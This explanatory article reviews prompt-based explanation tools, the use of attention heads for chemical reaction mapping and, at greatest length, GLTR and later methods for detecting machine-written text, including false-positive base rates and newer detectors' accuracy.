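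Strobelt later contributed to an IBM toolkit that explains a model's answer in terms of its prompt. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025), in *ICX360*, include three methods, none of which uses attention:

- MExGen removes or replaces parts of the prompt and measures how the answer changes. It starts with larger units such as sentences, then divides some of them further.
- CELL looks for small edits to the prompt that would produce a notably different answer, such as one that contradicts the original.
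- Token Highlighter uses gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to a given response.

The first two can work with models that return only text, which matters because many companies don't give outsiders access to their models' internals. The toolkit also checks importance scores by changing parts of the prompt in order of their scores and measuring the effect on the output. This directly tests whether those parts influence the output, which an attention line doesn't show. Wei and colleagues leave out mechanistic explanations, which require access to the internals, because their toolkit focuses on inputs.

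Several tools from 2026 also focus on model output. *LLMbench* puts two models' answers side by side and uses token probabilities to support close reading. *Beyond One Output* displays the range of answers a model can produce, and *Exposing the Unsaid* looks for bias across many sampled answers. Sampling many answers is a better way to study bias than comparing one sentence about a nurse with one about a doctor, though it doesn't locate the cause inside the model.

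### Attention heads in chemistry

Attention displays have had a more lasting use in chemistry. In *Extraction of organic chemistry grammar from unsupervised learning of chemical reactions*, Schwaller, Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to fill in masked parts of chemical reactions written as text. Using visual tools, they noticed that some attention heads connected each atom in the product to the atom it came from in the starting materials. The models learned this mapping, which chemists need for many purposes, without being trained on any examples of it.

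The team then ran the kind of follow-up test that the exBERT paper recommends. They turned the attention into an algorithm, RXNMapper, and used 1,000 reactions to choose the best head. Its mappings matched the reference for 96.8% of another 49,000 reactions. After the team examined the mismatches by hand, excluded questionable reactions and accepted equivalent mappings, the figure rose to 99.4%.

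The method is still in use, although the original test was less reliable than it appeared. In *RXNMapper-v2*, Grandjean, Raffaud and colleagues (2026) found errors in its reference data and chose the head again using a better set of 4,533 reactions. On a broader test, the original RXNMapper was right 85.1% of the time and a retrained version 87.3%. Both rely on a single attention head, and this measured accuracy justifies trusting it.

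Other chemists still treat attention as an explanation by itself. *Enzyme association for environmental biotransformation reactions through contrastive learning of reaction center-specific fingerprints* reports that one BERT model's attention missed some or all of the atoms involved in a reaction, and suggests this could explain why the model classified reactions poorly. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the attention pattern alone can't show that missing those atoms caused the errors.

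## Judging whether a machine wrote a text with GLTR

### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It held back the larger ones because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped the delay would give researchers time to reduce the risks and the public time to become warier of what they read.

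GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room, pronounced "glitter") appeared during this delay. Its makers could run the smallest GPT-2 themselves, but they had only OpenAI's published samples from the largest. They therefore had to judge the largest model's writing with a model less than a tenth of its size.

Solaiman and colleagues cited GLTR as evidence that visual tools can help people recognise generated text, and as a reason to combine human and machine judgement. They added that flagging a text as very probably synthetic is much easier than being confident that it isn't.

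In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. Methods at the time were accurate in the low to mid-90s percent. In November, OpenAI published its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the largest GPT-2's output. OpenAI considered this too low to use the detector without human judgement and other evidence, such as data about the accounts that post a text.

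### Three measures and four colours

GLTR relies on text generators favouring probable words, and in 2019 most of them did so by design. Some chose only from the model's top 40 predictions. Others lowered the "temperature", which shifts probability towards the words that are already most likely. Gehrmann and colleagues thought that fluent text required a bias of this kind.

For each word $x_i$ of a text, the detection model computes a probability $p(w)$ for every word $w$ that could have stood there, given the words before it. GLTR then takes three measures:

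$$\text{probability} = p(x_i), \qquad \text{rank} = 1 + \#\{w : p(w) > p(x_i)\}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Suppose the model is given "She poured a cup of" and assigns "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.25, and "water" and "milk" 0.125 each. The text continues with "coffee", which has rank 2 and half the probability of the top word. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. It would be 2 bits if the four words were equally likely, and 0 if the model gave "tea" a probability of 1. Entropy depends only on the model's predictions, so it would still be 1.75 bits if the text had continued with "milk".

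The main display colours each word by rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for everything beyond. These bands are so wide that all four drinks would be green, although "tea" is four times as likely as "milk". A second display therefore colours each word by the ratio of its probability to that of the top word. Three graphs above the text show how the colours, ratios and entropies are distributed. Pointing at a word shows the model's five best guesses for it. If the user switches from GPT-2 to BERT, each prediction uses up to 30 words on either side.

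GLTR's best-known example is a story that the largest GPT-2 model wrote from an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The story contains no purple words and very few red ones. The graphs show many high-probability choices and many positions where the detection model was confident (low entropy). A *New York Times* article has far more red and purple words and fewer low-entropy positions. On the project's website, Strobelt and Gehrmann point out that the red and purple words in a text nearly always carry its message.

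The colours can also help a reader notice features that GLTR doesn't measure. In the unicorn story, for example, the model keeps repeating the name Pérez where a human writer would sometimes use "he".

### Tests on articles and students

Gehrmann and colleagues first checked whether the measures could separate human from machine text without a reader. They took 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine texts were two sets of samples from the largest GPT-2, produced with different settings, and reports by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s software for covering local sport and elections. The human texts came from children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. The team trained simple classifiers on two human and two machine sources, tested them on the remaining two, and repeated this for every combination of sources.

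The GLTR paper reports its results as AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen machine text a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier using the share of words in each of the four colour bands reached 0.87 with GPT-2 as the detection model and 0.85 with BERT. One using average probability reached only 0.71 and 0.70, and its results varied much more between combinations. A classifier that counted words reached 0.63. Human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts did.

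Rank therefore worked well, even with a detection model that hadn't written the text. The word-counting classifier did poorly partly because it had only 200 training articles and was tested on sources it had never seen. Solaiman and colleagues found the opposite order in OpenAI's experiments, which compared GPT-2's output with ordinary web text. Counting words and word pairs gave 93% accuracy on text that the largest GPT-2 had generated by sampling from its top 40 predictions, while a threshold on total probability gave 83% to 85%. Gehrmann and colleagues didn't test entropy as a feature for the classifier. They only plotted it against rank, which showed that human writers choose unlikely words even where the model is confident.

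The other experiment tested 35 volunteers from a university class on language processing. They judged five texts without GLTR's colours, received a short tutorial, and judged five more with the colours, under a 90-second limit. Each set contained two GPT-2 texts, one Heliograf report and two *New York Times* paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them.

Three of the five texts were machine-made, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%. The students had no reason to do this because they didn't know the proportion, but the coloured round beat that simple strategy by only 12 points, compared with its 18-point gain over the first round. The coloured round also always came second, after the tutorial. The team assigned texts to the rounds at random, which rules out easier texts as the explanation, but practice and teaching may account for part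 of the gain. Measuring how much would have required a group that took the tutorial and then saw no colours.

The figures measure overall accuracy, which includes the human texts that students correctly accepted, although Gehrmann and colleagues' abstract describes the result as an improvement in the "detection-rate of fake text". They don't report separately how often students with the colours mistook a real article for a fake, which is the error that matters most to a writer under suspicion.

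The published numbers for the first round aren't quite consistent either. Students reportedly trusted 56.0% of all the texts, 51.4% of GPT-2's and 68.6% of Heliograf's, and their accuracy was given as 54.2%. But if everyone judged all five texts, those trust rates mean that students trusted about 54% of the real articles and were right about 47% of the time. Perhaps some answers were missing, or the team adjusted the accuracy for differences between students.

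### Where the colours mislead

GLTR's signal weakens when a generator also samples from its less probable predictions. The accuracy of OpenAI's word-counting classifier similarly fell from 93% to 74% when the largest GPT-2 sampled from all its predictions instead of the top 40. Gehrmann and colleagues reply that forcing unlikely words into a text makes it less coherent, so human readers may become suspicious instead. Solaiman and colleagues describe some supporting evidence from an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues, in which people found text from a model's top predictions harder to recognise than text from looser sampling. Automatic detectors showed the opposite pattern. With GPT-2, then, GLTR helped most with the texts that unaided readers found hardest to recognise. The reply is weaker for later models, which can write coherently with more varied words.

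A hidden prompt causes a different problem. If someone asks for an essay on a rare disease, the prompt makes the disease's name a likely word for the generator, but the detection model has only the essay to work from and may colour the name purple. Gehrmann and colleagues looked at some examples and thought that the influence of an opening passage faded fairly quickly, though they called for a proper study. GPT-2 only continued its prompt, whereas chat models are designed to follow instructions throughout an answer, so the influence of a hidden prompt probably lasts much longer.

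People can also write predictable text. In one Heliograf report, nearly everything except the names of players and teams was green or yellow, which correctly suggested that software had written it. But a person who writes match reports or form letters also uses stock phrases and might produce a similar pattern. Someone writing in a second language may also keep to common words. Gehrmann and colleagues tested neither case. They did account for whether the *readers* in their study were native speakers, and Strobelt and Gehrmann warn that a reader needs an advanced command of the language to tell whether an unusual word makes sense.

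GLTR gives no verdict and sets no threshold, so the reader has to make these judgements. That may protect a writer from a thoughtless accusation, but only if the reader knows that formulaic prose and second-language writing can look machine-written. Relying on a reader also makes the tool too slow for checking texts in bulk, which Strobelt and Gehrmann regard as its main limitation.

### False positives and base rates

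Anyone who checks texts in bulk needs a threshold for flagging them, which makes the false-positive rate crucial. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which 500 are machine-written. A detector that catches 90% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones will flag 450 machine-written essays and 475 human ones. Even with this seemingly accurate detector, more than half of the accused students would be innocent.

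The result depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all those checked. If half of the essays were machine-written, as in many laboratory tests, the same detector would flag 4,500 machine texts and 250 human ones. With the original 500 machine-written essays, a false-positive rate of 1% would still mean 95 false accusations, and a rate of 0.01% would mean about one. This is why OpenAI asked for such high accuracy, and why an AUC of 0.87 isn't enough to tell whether a method is safe to use on students.

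### GLTR's measures on newer models

In its first month, the GLTR demo had 30,000 page views and the accompanying article 21,000, and news websites and policy researchers contacted the team. Adelani and colleagues were among the early users of GLTR's idea. They tried a threshold on unexpected words to detect fake Yelp and Amazon reviews, but according to Solaiman and colleagues, their best result, 97% accuracy, came from another detector, GROVER.

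Researchers now mostly use GLTR's measures without its colours, as baselines for new detectors. A common one is log-rank, the average logarithm of the ranks in a text. The logarithm makes the step from rank 1 to rank 10 count as much as the step from 100 to 1,000. *AEyeDE* by Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested GLTR itself, as an automatic detector that uses all three measures. Other papers tested measures derived from GLTR's: log-rank in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), log-rank and entropy in *DetectAnyLLM* by Fu, Guo and Li (2025), and average log probability in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026). The table shows how many machine texts each method detected at a fixed false-positive rate.

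| Method | Who wrote the machine texts | False-positive rate | Machine texts caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | Four older models, including the largest GPT-2 | 1% | 11–45% | Nourbakhsh and colleagues |
| GLTR | Early ChatGPT | 1% | 97.6% | Nourbakhsh and colleagues |
| Log-rank | Six early chat models | 1% | 15–97% | *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* |
| Log-rank | 17 models, 13 of them proprietary | 5% | 2.2% | Fu and colleagues |
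| Entropy | The same 17 models | 5% | 11% | Fu and colleagues |
| Average log probability | Models from 2023 to 2025, in three collections | 5% | 9–15% | Tang and colleagues |

GLTR's measures can still work very well on a single generator, such as early ChatGPT, but a user rarely knows which model may have written a text. On the 17 models, log-rank did worse than flagging 5% of texts at random, which would catch 5% of the machine-written ones. Entropy, which the original classifier test had left out, did somewhat better. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that probability-based methods fail as developers train models to imitate human writing more closely.

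A larger detection model doesn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues used Falcon-7B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters as GLTR's GPT-2, and found that the assumption that machine-written text is more predictable than human text could be false. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, average log probability had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that its texts were nearly always less predictable than human ones. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUC was 0.78. Reversing the rule would therefore improve detection of the 20B model's texts but worsen detection of the 120B model's.

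The probabilities can still help detect machine-written text. Tang and colleagues' method computes each word's probability twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the word before it. It then checks whether the earlier text raised the probability by more than the detection model predicts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 80% of machine texts on average, but only 37% of those by GPT-OSS-20B. Fu and colleagues instead trained a model for detection and caught 78% of the text from their 17 generators. Both methods would still produce the 475 false accusations in the university example.

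The best current detectors do far better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and several general-purpose models that received only a text and a request to judge it. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini one. In the university example, either would correctly flag about 485 texts and make at most one false accusation. One author works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, but the study covers 24 public datasets, and accuracy fell only slightly on stories that appeared after the models' training.

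This ability is recent. GPT-4o, from 2024, was only 55% accurate in the same study. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) also reports that most of the newest models rarely mistook human texts for machine-written ones or the reverse, whereas GPT-4o wrongly flagged a comparatively large share of human texts.

General-purpose models can also explain a verdict in words and quote the passages that led to it, which comes close to GLTR's aim of helping readers without technical training. But their reasons aren't always good. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date from before modern language models existed. On texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it used this argument. GLTR's colours directly show the results of a calculation, while a written explanation may not reflect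 how the model reached its answer.

Some people can now recognise machine-written text without GLTR's colours. In an ACL 2025 study, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people who often used ChatGPT for writing to judge 300 articles, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. The students in GLTR's study had much less experience of generated text and very little time.

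Text that people and models write together is harder to judge. In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested log-rank on Chinese texts and found an AUC of 0.75 when a model had continued a short human opening, but 0.62 when it had thoroughly rewritten a human text. The right answer is also unclear because definitions of "AI-generated" differ. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded how 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, most of them with a model's help, and found that detectors often did well under one definition but not under others. A sentence that a model polished at the writer's request might count as machine-written under one university's rules and as permitted help under another's.
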